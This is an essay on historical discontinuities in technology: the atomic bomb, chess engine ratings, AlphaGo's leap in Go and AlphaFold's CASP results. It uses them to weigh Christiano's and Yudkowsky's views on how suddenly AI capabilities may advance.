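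On the night of 9–10 March 1945, about 280 American B-29 bombers set fire to Tokyo, burning some 16 square miles of the city and killing at least 80,000 people, perhaps 100,000. Five months later, a single B-29 dropped the atomic bomb that destroyed about 5 square miles of Hiroshima and killed between 70,000 people, counting only immediate deaths, and 140,000, counting deaths by the end of the year. The atomic bomb was no leap in deaths per raid, but it reduced the number of aircraft needed to destroy a city by a factor of perhaps a hundred. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, suspects that the number of aircraft matters more than deaths per raid, because aeroplanes and their crews seem to have cost much more than the bombs they carried.

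Yudkowsky expected this kind of argument, and in the transcript by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky he asked whether Christiano would care to "write off the atomic bomb too". He said that the bomb arguably did not change who won the war, that Japan surrendered partly because it believed America had far more bombs than it really had, and that somebody could surely draw a graph of destruction against total spending that made the bomb look like business as usual. He is right about the graph, since Christiano's calculation comes close to being one. But such a graph would be useful for judging whether a country that had spent the same money on ordinary bombers in 1945 would have been hopelessly outclassed, which it would have been by 1950 but not that year.

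### The country that built it

Christiano calls the bomb "the outer limit of what looks plausible", a case where somebody could spend $100 billion for a chance at overwhelming military superiority. He thinks it is no coincidence that the country that spent the most on weapons built the bomb. He puts America's share of the world's spending on munitions at about 35%, with the Manhattan Project taking a couple of percent of the total. Grace puts the project's cost at about 1% of one year's American output.

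New physics caused the jump in energy per kilogram of explosive. A jump in total weapons spending doesn't explain it, because the Manhattan Project took only a small share of an already enormous budget. But the money was still essential. About 90% of it went on building factories and producing fissile material, and a country with a tenth of America's budget would have struggled to risk that much on something that might not work.

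Bensinger accepts that the bomb needed rare materials and a huge engineering effort, but attributes this to the physics of uranium. He argues that if the physics had allowed it, one scientist would have built a bomb quietly, as Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem. I think he is right. The bomb fits Christiano's rule that big results take big efforts, but a single case can't show whether the rule holds in general or whether enriching uranium just happens to be hard.

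### Threshold, leap and effect

The Chicago pile crossed a famous threshold in physics, a self-sustaining chain reaction, but produced only about half a watt. Nuclear power uses the same fission reaction as the bomb, yet Christiano notes that it does not seem to have been much of a leap. Crossing a threshold in physics therefore need not produce a leap in anything people pay for. Leaps can also happen without such a threshold, as with the *Great Eastern*, which was simply a much bigger ship.

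Whether the atomic bomb had a sudden effect on the world is a separate question. America was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until August 1949. Christiano thinks a four-year lead would have been decisive, and that no other technology gives so much power from so short a lead. Commenters on his post disagreed, pointing out that America had fewer than a hundred bombs even in 1948 and would have had to deliver them in slow bombers that Soviet jets might have shot down. One commenter added that a four-year lead in tanks or fighter aircraft would also have decided the Second World War, which would make the bomb less unusual.

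The aeroplane and the atomic bomb differ most clearly in how much they had to improve between first working and becoming important. An aeroplane that could barely fly had little practical use, and the Wrights and their successors spent years improving it where anyone interested could watch. An atomic bomb that barely worked was hardly worth building, so the first one America used destroyed a city. By about 1939 most physicists had come to think such a bomb was possible, and the Chicago pile gave those inside the project further evidence, but almost everyone else found out on 6 August 1945.

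## Chess engines

A weak chess program still works, unlike an aeroplane that cannot take off, so programmers could measure their programs at every level from beginner upwards. The best programs improved at a nearly constant rate for decades. Chess is therefore one of the gradualists' strongest cases, especially because the press treated several events along the way as revolutions.

### Elo ratings

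The usual metric for playing strength is the Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for human players. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. The difference between two players' ratings predicts what share of the points each will take:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) ÷ 400))

Equally rated players each expect to score 50%. A player rated 100 points above the opponent expects 64%, and one rated 200 points above expects 76%. After each game the loser gives up some rating points to the winner, and an upset moves more points than an expected result. Human ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2882, the record Magnus Carlsen set in 2014.

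The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every engine's rating would change none of the predictions. A rating is therefore meaningful only within a group of players who play one another. Engines mostly play other engines, and their ratings drift away from human ones. Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* lists the corrections that one testing group, the Swedish Chess Computer Association, made for this reason. The association lowered its whole list by about 180 points in several steps between 1985 and 1989, and by another 100 in 2000 because the top engines' ratings were too high compared with those of humans.

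Such corrections are hardly possible now, because the best engines are too far ahead of human players. The best program in 2021 was rated 3547, and Carlsen at his peak would expect to score about two points in a hundred games against it. Pohl (2026), who runs one of the current rating lists, calls his numbers "Celo", for computer Elo, and says that no realistic human-scale ratings exist for engines.

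### The Swedish list

The Swedish association plays programs against one another on standard computers at tournament speeds, over thousands of games. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, the computer scientist Ed Felten estimates that the best engines' ratings have risen by about 50 points a year over the long run. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* fitted a straight line to the ratings of the association's top program at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018, and found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate.

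The one notable departure from the trend came in 2008, when Deep Rybka 3 overtook its predecessor, Rybka 2.3.1. It was roughly 200 points above the trend, or four years of progress at 50 points a year. But the association had begun moving its tests to faster computers. Katja Grace noted in a 2013 report, quoted by AI Impacts, that the average program on the list gained 120 points at the same time. Two other rating lists, which had not changed their hardware, also showed huge jumps for Rybka. The new engine and the new computers probably each account for about half of the jump.

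AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that machines took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman level. It starts from a 1957 program rated about 800 and ends in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish list, passing the 2851 of Garry Kasparov, the top human at the time. Both ends are uncertain. The 1957 rating comes from a graph whose sources AI Impacts could not find, and without the list's correction in 2000, an engine would have passed Kasparov's rating about two years sooner. Counting instead to 1997, when a machine first beat a world champion in a match, gives 40 years.

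Even against a single champion, the best engine takes eight years to go from 200 rating points below to 200 above if it gains 50 points a year. Its expected score rises from 24% to 76% over that time.

### Deep Blue, AlphaZero and neural evaluation

A chess engine looks ahead through possible moves and replies, then evaluates the positions it reaches. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov 3½–2½ in May 1997, relied on looking ahead very fast. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) reports that Deep Blue had 480 special-purpose processors and examined 200 million positions a second. It did not affect the Swedish rating list, which covers programs on ordinary computers.

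IBM's engineers had planned Deep Blue with a rule of thumb that ten times the speed adds 200 rating points. Thompson and colleagues found that the computing power behind chess programs grew by 38% a year on average, or tenfold about every seven years. A sponsor who paid for ten times the usual hardware could therefore have an engine of a given strength about seven years early. Rybka passed Kasparov's rating nine years after Deep Blue's match, which gives a rough estimate of how far ahead of the trend Deep Blue was. Even on this generous estimate, the jump was less than ten years of progress, and it came with a rise in inputs, one of the things on the checklist.

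AlphaZero looked more like a break in the trend. DeepMind's program started with only the rules of chess, learned by playing against itself, and in December 2017 played Stockfish, the leading conventional engine. *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match* reported 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses after four hours of learning. AlphaZero judged each position with a large neural network and examined far fewer positions than Stockfish did. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) gives the speeds as 80,000 positions a second for AlphaZero and 70 million for Stockfish.

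Stockfish's supporters thought its match against AlphaZero was unfair. AlphaZero ran on four of Google's specialised AI processors, while Stockfish had 64 processor threads and one gigabyte of memory for stored positions, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. In a reply that the forum user Pineta posted in *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*, Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, objected that the version of Stockfish used was a year old, had far too little memory, and was running more threads than anyone had properly tested. The fixed limit of one minute a move also prevented Stockfish from spending extra time on critical positions, a feature its authors had worked hard on.

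DeepMind responded with a longer match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, in which each side had three hours a game plus 15 seconds a move. DeepMind (2018) reported that AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. AlphaZero also won matches against a newer Stockfish and against a version with a strong opening book, a store of prepared first moves. According to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (2018), the book helped Stockfish win a substantial number of games, but not enough to win the match.

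The objections matter less once the scores are converted to ratings. AlphaZero took 64% of the points in the first match, equivalent to a lead of 100 rating points, and 57% in the second, a lead of about 50. The version of Stockfish it played was a year old by the first match and slightly older by the second, and ordinary progress should have added about 50 points since its release. AlphaZero was therefore about a year ahead of trend on the first result and on trend on the second. DeepMind had pulled far ahead of its rivals in Go but gained little on them in chess, where there were many more good programs to beat.

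AlphaZero's method differed from earlier engines' much more than its rating did. AlphaZero would have been a huge leap on a graph of how long a program takes to get from the rules of chess to beating the best engine. Its four-hour training time is hard to interpret, however, because it is elapsed time and doesn't account for how much computing power DeepMind used.

In January 2020 the Stockfish team released version 11, which still used evaluation rules written by people, and rated it 150 Elo points above the version that had lost to AlphaZero. That gain was larger than AlphaZero's winning margin and averaged about 50 points for each year since the losing version came out.

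In August 2020, Stockfish adopted a neural network too. Its hand-written rules had scored positions by concepts that chess experts chose. The replacement, called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network", learned from the evaluations of millions of positions. A typical move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program recalculates only a small part of the network and runs quickly on an ordinary processor. Programmers had first used the technique in shogi, or Japanese chess. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a gain of about 90 rating points in two tests, of 60,000 and 40,000 games.

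Doggers reported in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* a gain of 130 points over Stockfish 11, released about eight months earlier. That put Stockfish 12 roughly two years ahead of the trend of 50 points a year. A commenter in the forum thread *SPCC* guessed that the conventional version would need about three years to catch up.

Stockfish's jump barely shows on the Swedish rating list. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-12* (2022) puts Stockfish 11 at 3535 and Stockfish 12 at 3554, a gain of 19 points, with an error margin of about 30 on each rating. *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2022-01* (2022) shows that the rival engine Komodo gained over 100 points from neural evaluation, but it started so far behind that this did little to raise the record. Engines may gain less against varied opponents than against their own older versions, which would explain part of the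 gap between the two measurements of Stockfish's gain.

### The rating lists up to 2026

*The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) includes the first engine rated above 3600, Lc0, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's approach. The SSDF ratings and Pohl's come from different groups of games, so only changes within each list are meaningful.

| Date | Engine | Rating | List |
|---|---|---|---|
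| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2902 | Swedish |
| July 2020 | Leader of the list | 3558 | Swedish |
| December 2022 | Lc0 0.28.2 | 3575 | Swedish |
| May 2023 | Lc0 0.29.0 | 3610 | Swedish |
| June 2023 | Stockfish 16 | 3811 | Pohl |
| September 2024 | Stockfish 17 | 3846 | Pohl |
| January 2026 | Stockfish 18 | 3875 | Pohl |
| September 2026 | Stockfish 19 | 3905 | Pohl |
| November 2026 | Stockfish, development version | 3920 | Pohl |

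The leading Swedish rating rose by about 47 points a year from 2006 to July 2020, then by only about 18 a year to May 2023. Pohl's figures rose by about 32 a year from 2023 to 2026, but he starts games from openings that favour White, which reduces draws and makes differences between engines easier to see. Black won 41 of the latest 39,000 games. Progress has slowed on both measures, and neither has jumped since 2020.

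### Why the curve is smooth

Search turns computing power into playing strength at a predictable rate. In Thompson and colleagues' simplified example, each side has ten possible moves per turn, so looking four moves ahead means checking 10,000 positions and looking six ahead means checking a million. Each extra move multiplies the work by the same factor. When computing power grows by a steady percentage each year, engines can therefore look a steady number of moves further ahead each year, and their ratings rise in a roughly straight line.

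In a test of 31 programs from 1957 to 2019, ten times the computing power went with 242 more Elo points. An independent estimate by the Stockfish team fits this quite well. The team estimated that Stockfish 11, on an ordinary four-core computer, could play evenly with the human champion using a thousandth of the champion's time. By the 242-point rule, cutting its time a thousandfold would lower its rating by 726 points, and Stockfish 11's Swedish rating was 653 points above Carlsen's best.

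Computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in strength among the 31 programs. Thompson and colleagues attribute the remaining 12% to everything else, including better software, but that share is probably too small. Software and hardware improved over the same years, so a fit of ratings against computing power attributes the gains from both to hardware. If the Deep Blue team's figure of 200 points is right, hardware explains about 28 of the 38 points that programs gained in an average year, and software explains the rest, about a quarter. Thompson and colleagues also cite a study estimating that a modern program on a 1994 desktop computer would have played at Kasparov's level. Better software could therefore have replaced Deep Blue's special processors, but nobody yet knew how to write it.

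Extra hardware also seems to improve engines less than it used to. The Swedish testers ran four recent engines on both a four-core computer and a newer eight-core one with a clock speed 50% higher. Based only on cores and clock speed, the newer machine is three times as fast, so the rule predicts a gain of about 115 points, but the engines gained between 19 and 85. The comparison is rough because programs rarely make full use of extra cores.

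Competition also keeps the curve smooth. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) includes a list for a form of chess with shuffled starting positions. Twenty engines on that list were within 100 points of the top, and without Stockfish the top rating would have been 7 points lower. Stockfish's code is also public, so rivals can study any improvement.

Volunteers lend the Stockfish project their computers to test each proposed change, and at its busiest the system has played 25,600 games a minute. With this much testing, programmers can detect and keep gains of a few points, so engines' ratings rise in small steps. Christiano's view predicts this pattern for a crowded field with quick feedback. But progress looks smooth partly because ratings are recorded often. A graph with one point a year would show the gains from neural networks in 2020 as a single step.

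### The ceiling and the scale

Chess ratings have a limit, which is the rating of a perfect player. Felten explains why with the example of an engine that makes a mistake on 1% of its moves in fifty-move games. It plays about half its games without error, and in those games it would at least break even on average against a perfect player. It therefore scores at least 25% overall against that player, which puts its rating at most about 200 points below the limit. The researcher Ken Regan estimated the limit at around 3600 from his work on engines' error rates. Felten, writing soon after AlphaZero appeared, expected ratings to level off within a few years.

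The slowdown on the Swedish list fits Regan's forecast fairly well. Ratings above 3600 do not refute it, since different lists have different starting points, but Pohl's results show that engines were still improving in November 2026.

Felten also addressed the objection that a straight line on the Elo scale hides accelerating progress. A rescaled rating that multiplies by ten for every 400 Elo points would predict the same game results. On that scale, a gain of 50 Elo points a year becomes growth of 33% a year, which doubles the rating about every two and a half years. He prefers the Elo scale because chess officials adopted it long before this argument, and because the US Chess Federation's classes of player are evenly spaced on it, 200 points apart. A commenter replied that games only show which player is better, so any scale is arbitrary.

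The commenter is probably right about how fast quality is growing, since "twice as good at chess" has no agreed meaning. But the choice of scale doesn't affect whether an engine broke the trend. AI Impacts takes logarithms of exponential metrics, so the engine is the same number of years ahead on either scale.

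## AlphaGo and its successors

When DeepMind turned to chess, it had many strong rivals and ended up roughly on trend. In Go, its rivals were mostly hobbyists and university groups, and within two years of its first match it was about ten years ahead of trend. The ten-year figure is Christiano's, so he and Yudkowsky agree that DeepMind made a leap in Go. They disagree about why, and about whether similar leaps could happen in more important kinds of AI.

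### Computer Go before AlphaGo

Two Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. A weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, so the number of extra stones that makes a game even measures the gap between two players. Amateur grades are about one stone apart and run from 30 kyu, for a beginner, up to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan to 7 dan. Professionals have nine separate dan grades, which computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* treats as a third of a stone apart.

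The first Go program dates from 1968. Programs were probably better than human beginners by 1987, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020). Until 2000, the winner of the Ing Cup, a computer tournament, played young trainee professionals who gave it a handicap. Grace used these games in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) to estimate that the best programs gained slightly less than one stone a year, though unevenly. The handicap they needed fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, and didn't fall at all over another three years.

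Go programs lagged far behind chess programs because nobody could write a good rule for judging an unfinished position. A chess program can count pieces, but a Go stone that looks lost may matter fifty moves later. Looking further ahead therefore helped little, and faster computers barely improved the best Go programs from about 2000 to 2006.

*Monte Carlo tree search* changed this in 2006. The program plays thousands of quick, largely random games from the current position to the end, where the score is easy to count, and records how often each move leads to a win. In the standard version, called UCT, the program next tries whichever move has the highest value of

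share of games won + c × √(ln N ÷ n)

Here N is the number of simulated games that have passed through the position, n is the number that tried this move, and c is a constant. The second term is large for moves that have hardly been tried, so the program keeps returning to them while spending most of its time on promising ones. Many processors can share the work, so extra computing power became useful again. Grace's 2013 report estimates a gain of around 100 Elo points for each doubling of computing power, and less as programs get stronger.

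Between 2009 and 2013 the Go program Zen gained close to one dan a year on KGS, a website where people and programs play one another. By about 2012 Zen and Crazy Stone were strong amateurs, at roughly 4 or 5 dan. Progress then slowed, as measured by the highest rank any program held on KGS. It sped up again after late 2014, when programmers began using convolutional neural networks, which are good at recognising patterns in images.

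According to *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, a March 2016 essay by the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, one or two researchers at Facebook had built a program that reached a solid 5 dan, two or three grades better than a few months earlier. The essay adds that an experimental version of the Go program Zen, reportedly also using neural networks, briefly held a rank of 7 dan in January 2016. So other Go programs were already improving quickly with neural networks when DeepMind announced AlphaGo's first victory that month.

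### What people expected

In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in computer Go and forecast that programs would overtake the best humans in four years, which was one year too early. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, told *Wired* that it would take another ten years or so. Michael Bowling, who led the work that essentially solved one form of poker, told Brundage in early 2015 that it would take five years at most. At about the same time, game-AI experts at a gathering generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another large company could speed up progress.

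Brundage knew of no careful survey of expert opinion, and thought the claim that experts had expected a long wait rested on a few selected remarks. His correction is fair, but it doesn't show that AlphaGo simply continued the trend. Yamashita made his forecast before the slowdown, and Brundage thinks Yamashita would probably have predicted a later date if he had made the forecast again in early 2015. The forecast was nearly right partly because the later leap roughly offset the slowdown.

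### AlphaGo

AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search and added two kinds of neural network. A *policy network* suggested moves to consider, and a *value network* estimated from the position alone who would win. DeepMind trained a policy network to imitate human moves from a large collection of games on the KGS Go server, then improved it by having it play against itself. The value network learned to predict the winner from these self-play games. During a match, the policy network limited the search to a few sensible moves, and the program judged the positions the search reached by combining the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game.

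Researchers had tried versions of most of these ideas in the 1990s. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) lists a 1997 program that learned Go by playing against itself and a 1999 network that narrowed down the moves to consider, but nobody had scaled such a system to anything near AlphaGo's level. This supports Yudkowsky's argument that AlphaGo contained very little new technology, yet broke the trend in playing strength. It also supports Christiano, because much of what the older systems lacked was scale, which costs money.

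Without the search, the networks still won 85% of games against Pachi, a good conventional program. *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025) also reports that the full AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other programs. It still won 77% of games against Crazy Stone and 86% against Zen when it gave them extra stones.

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the three-time European champion, by five games to none, though Fan won two of five informal games played under shorter time limits. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, by four games to one. In May 2017 a version called Master beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world.

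In October 2017, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which trained without human games. It began with random play. Its search, guided by its neural network, found somewhat better moves than the network would have chosen alone. DeepMind trained the network to predict those moves and the winner of each game, and the improved network made the next round of search stronger. Silver and Hassabis (2017) report in *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's own account, that after three days of training the program won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee, and that after 40 days it won 89 of 100 games against Master.

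AlphaGo Zero used only one network and no quick simulated games. It ran on four of Google's AI processors (TPUs), while the version that beat Lee had used 48. Search still added around 2,000 Elo points, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). Without it, AlphaGo Zero would have been about as strong as the version that beat Fan Hui.

### How far ahead of trend

Christiano estimated the size of the leap during his conversation with Yudkowsky on 21 September 2021, raising his estimate as he went. By his count, Go programs had gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015, and the best programs of 2012 were at 4 or 5 dan. The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui about four years later was four or five stones stronger, with one of those stones due to more computing power, so it was roughly on trend. DeepMind's later system was about eight stones stronger again. Christiano reckoned that this put it 7 to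 10 stones ahead of trend, about three of them due to computing power, and estimated the lead at five or six years.

Yudkowsky distrusted the unit. He suspected that somebody had searched for a measure that made the result look predictable in hindsight, and said that going from a 5-dan amateur to a 9-dan professional in four years was an enormous leap. Christiano answered that the graph of stones dated from before AlphaGo, and that he was only using "stone" as a name for a fixed number of Elo points. But he agreed that his description had understated the gap, and he did the sum again in Elo:

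1. Programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year.
2. DeepMind's system was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012.
3. At the old rate, 3,200 points would have taken 3,200 ÷ 200 = 16 years.
4. Only 5 years had passed, so the system was 16 − 5 = 11 years ahead of trend.
5. Better hardware during play accounted for at least 2 of those years, which leaves at most 9.
6. Ratings based on a program's games against its own relatives exaggerate large gaps, so the true figure was perhaps 7 to 9.

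He later said his best guess, all things considered, was 10 years, which he agreed was "just a lot bigger than 5". He did not explain why it was higher than the range he had just given. The change of unit accounts for only part of the increase. On DeepMind's scale, one stone equals 230 Elo points, and at 230 points a year the same gain would be about 9 years ahead instead of 11, before any deductions. The rest comes from how much he deducted for computing power and inflated ratings.

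Christiano called the later system AlphaZero, but the paper he cited is about AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero made the 3,200-point gain after 40 days of training. AlphaZero came two months later and also played chess and shogi, as *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* describes. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, a lead of only about 70 Elo points.

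DeepMind's published ratings support that gain. Silver and Hassabis show Crazy Stone at about 1,900 points and AlphaGo Zero above 5,000, and *truth from zero* (2017) gives AlphaGo Zero's exact rating as 5,185. The difference is nearly 3,300 points. The ratings also agree with the match results. AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against Master, which implies a lead of about 360 points, and its rating was nearly 400 points higher.

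It is less clear when programs reached the starting point of 1,900. Silver and Hassabis give no date for their version of Crazy Stone, and if it was a program of 2015, only two years had passed before AlphaGo Zero instead of five. This table repeats Christiano's sum for each version, at 200 points a year and before any deductions:

| Version | Date | Rating | Years ahead if Crazy Stone's rating dates from 2012 | Years ahead if it dates from 2015 |
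|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui | October 2015 | 3,100 | 3 | 6 |
| AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 3,700 | 5 | 8 |
| AlphaGo Master | May 2017 | 4,800 | 9.5 | 12.5 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 11.4 | 14.4 |

In January 2016 Yudkowsky wrote that the Fan Hui result was at least a decade ahead of trend. On these figures, the version that beat Fan Hui was only three to six years ahead, though DeepMind's programs were about a decade ahead by 2017. He later said that the Fan Hui result had shocked him most and that AlphaGo Zero had been a milder surprise, although AlphaGo Zero was much further ahead.

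Christiano's deductions are hard to check. His two years for hardware equal 400 points, or four doublings of computing power at 100 points each, so he was allowing for about 16 times as much computing power during play. Ratings far above human level also depend on which opponents are used to link them to human ratings. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* gives one version of AlphaZero human-scale ratings from 3174 to 3813, depending on the link. That 639-point range equals about three years of progress at the old rate.

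By AI Impacts' definitions, DeepMind's work on Go is close to the ten-year line between an ordinary advance and a moderate discontinuity. No single version crossed that line, since each was about one to six years ahead of the one before. Together, the versions did cross it if the deductions were small. It may be better to say that the best rating rose by about 1,000 points a year from October 2015 to October 2017, five times the old rate.

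### Passing through the human range

People also disagree about whether Go programs passed "instantly" through the range of human ability. In a 2025 online discussion, one commenter suggested that they went almost at once from too weak to train against to far too strong for anyone. Alexander earlier wrote that programs went from never having won a professional game to world champion in six months. No program had beaten a professional in an even game by September 2015, and Lee lost to AlphaGo in March 2016.

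Another commenter replied that Zen was already 5 dan in 2011, better than the vast majority of hobbyists, and that people used it for practice. He thought that by 2014 it was useful even to players preparing to become professionals. After the Fan Hui match, Lee said he could beat AlphaGo, and the commenter believed Lee was right at the time. Five months later, Lee still won one game out of five. The commenter accepted Alexander's dates but said that leaving out 2011 to 2015, when programs were about as good as the strongest amateurs, made the progress look more sudden than it was.

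How long Go programs took to cross the human range depends on which part of the range is measured. Grace estimated in 2020 that they took more than thirty years to go from beginner to superhuman level. But the professional range, from 1 dan to 9 dan, covers less than three stones if each grade is a third of a stone. A program gaining one stone a year would have crossed it in under three years without any sudden jump. AlphaGo crossed most of it in months. Hobbyists therefore had several years to see programs overtake them, while the best professionals had very little time.

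Yudkowsky pointed out that the same stretch had taken much longer in chess, and saw this as a sign that AI progress is speeding up. Another possible explanation is that chess programmers added computing power gradually over decades, while DeepMind added a great deal to Go at once.

### A small field meets a large laboratory

Christiano says the leap happened because hardly anyone had been investing in Go. Grace's 2013 report lists nine programs written by individuals or pairs, including Zen, Crazy Stone and Pachi, and five written by university groups. DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, put 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo, including David Silver and Aja Huang, who had long experience of computer Go.

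The difference in hardware was even larger. At one computer Go event in November 2014, the programs ran on two-core laptops, according to computer-go.info. Eleven months later, AlphaGo played Fan Hui using 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors (GPUs). Brundage found no earlier Go program that used more than about 36 ordinary processors, though Facebook's program used up to 64 GPUs.

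DeepMind also tested AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware, and Brundage used the results to separate the effect of the method from that of the hardware. The smallest version, with 48 processors and one GPU, had a rating of about 2,200, while the largest was well above 3,000. Brundage thought the smallest was only slightly better than Crazy Stone and perhaps no better than the latest Zen, though on DeepMind's scale it was about 300 points above Crazy Stone, or a year and a half of ordinary progress. He suggested tracking the best program on a small hardware budget separately from the best on a huge one, since comparing AlphaGo with Crazy Stone mixes the two.

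The day before the match with Lee, Brundage extrapolated from the relationship between hardware and strength to estimate AlphaGo's rating with the longer thinking time it would have. Without assuming any improvement in the program, he got about 3,500, roughly Lee's level. AlphaGo's rating for that match was about 3,700. Anyone who had known DeepMind's budget and test results could have predicted Lee's defeat, but hardly anyone outside the company had that information until January 2016.

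The hardware used during play explains much less of the later versions' strength. AlphaGo Zero was almost 1,500 Elo points stronger than the version that beat Lee, on a twelfth as many processors. Silver and Hassabis credit the change of algorithm. Training still took a great deal of computing power. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) reports that ELF OpenGo, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero's method, needed two weeks on 2,000 GPUs to reach superhuman level. Computing power therefore helps to explain AlphaGo Zero's strength too, but no amount of it would have produced the same result with the methods of 2012.

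After DeepMind published the method, others soon improved on it. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) introduced KataGo, another open-source program, which matched ELF OpenGo's strength using about a fiftieth of the computing power in training. This suggests that Go still had many easy gains left, as Christiano would expect of a neglected field.

Gwern objected to treating AlphaGo as the continuation of a trend. In a comment that Alexander later quoted on Astral Codex Ten, he said that progress with Monte Carlo tree search had stagnated before AlphaGo, and that in 2021 programs relying on it alone were still far weaker than human champions. The slowdown before 2014 supports him. If he is right, AlphaGo required a new method, and more money for the old ones would not have produced it. But Facebook's program also combined neural networks with search and gained several grades within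 months, so progress would probably have sped up without DeepMind, though not by as much.

Yudkowsky replied that the explanation is little comfort about AI, since he thinks the decisive system could come from a similarly neglected area. He also did not recall the AI field announcing, a year before AlphaGo, that it was about to beat the professionals. The laboratory that built AlphaGo soon gave him another example with AlphaFold.

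Christiano accepted part of this. He said that if improving AI were like playing Go, and spending could go from a few individuals to $10 billion from Google within a few years, the final stage could be faster than the most extreme scenario he found plausible. Yudkowsky answered that his forecast allowed for such a surge in spending but did not depend on it.

Whether the comparison with Go holds depends on how one defines a field. Few people worked on computer Go in 2014, but many worked on neural networks. After any future leap, someone could say that the particular method behind it had been neglected, so Christiano's explanation can be tested only if he says in advance what counts as crowded. He did so in November 2021, when he said that whatever leads to transformative AI will have more work behind it than language models had that year. A leap to transformative AI from a field as small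 as computer Go would prove him wrong.

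## AlphaFold and protein structure prediction

DeepMind began work on proteins in 2016, the year AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Its program AlphaFold won the field's main contest in 2018, and a redesigned version, AlphaFold 2, won again in 2020 by a margin that astonished specialists. Independent judges had scored predictions every two years since 1994, so this jump is better documented than most. Its size depends on whether the 2018 win counts as part of the earlier trend.

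### The problem and the contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can easily read the sequence of amino acids from the gene, but finding the shape usually takes laborious experiments, such as growing crystals of the protein and studying how X-rays scatter off them. *Structure prediction* means calculating the shape from the sequence.

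The contest is called CASP, for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. Its organisers collect proteins whose shapes experimenters have just worked out but not published, or will soon work out. They send out the sequences, and entrants usually have three weeks to return predicted shapes. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results without knowing who made each prediction.

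The main score is the *global distance test* (GDT), which runs from 0 to 100. Software lays the predicted chain over the real one and counts the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and the score is the average of the four percentages:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4

Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019) give a rough guide to the scores in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*. A random shape scores between 20 and 30. Above about 50 the overall fold is correct, and above about 75 many of the finer details are too. Because experiments have errors of their own, a prediction that scores above 90 is about as good as an experiment.

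The hardest targets are proteins that resemble nothing whose shape is already known, which leaves entrants without a template to copy.

| Contest | Best scores on the hardest targets |
|---|---|
| 1996 | Below 20 |
| About 2002 to 2012 | Nearly flat |
| 2014 | A slight rise |
| 2016 | 52.9 |
| 2018 | 65.7 |
| 2020 | 87.0 |

These figures are not fully comparable. The averages for 2016 and 2018, from CASP's own summary, use the best prediction submitted for each target. AlphaFold alone averaged 61.4 in 2018, according to DeepMind's paper *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks*. The 2020 figure, from Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition*, is AlphaFold 2's median. The targets also change each time. Kryshtafovych and his colleagues found very little difference in average difficulty between 2014 and 2018, but the 2020 targets were harder than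 those of the previous few contests, so the last rise probably slightly understates the improvement.

### AlphaFold in 2018

The 2018 methods relied on an idea from the 1990s. Related proteins in different species have similar shapes but slightly different sequences. If a change at one position tends to come with a change at another, the two positions probably touch, because the second change makes up for the first. These paired changes are called *co-evolution*, and researchers used them to predict which parts of a chain are in contact.

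For many years only about 20% of predicted contacts were right. Better statistics raised the best team's figure to 27% in 2014 and 47% in 2016, and neural networks raised it to 70% in 2018. Several groups were close behind the leader. Jinbo Xu's group had shown in 2016 that neural networks could improve contact prediction, and a few weeks before the 2018 results came out, Xu posted a paper on predicting distances between amino acids instead of contacts.

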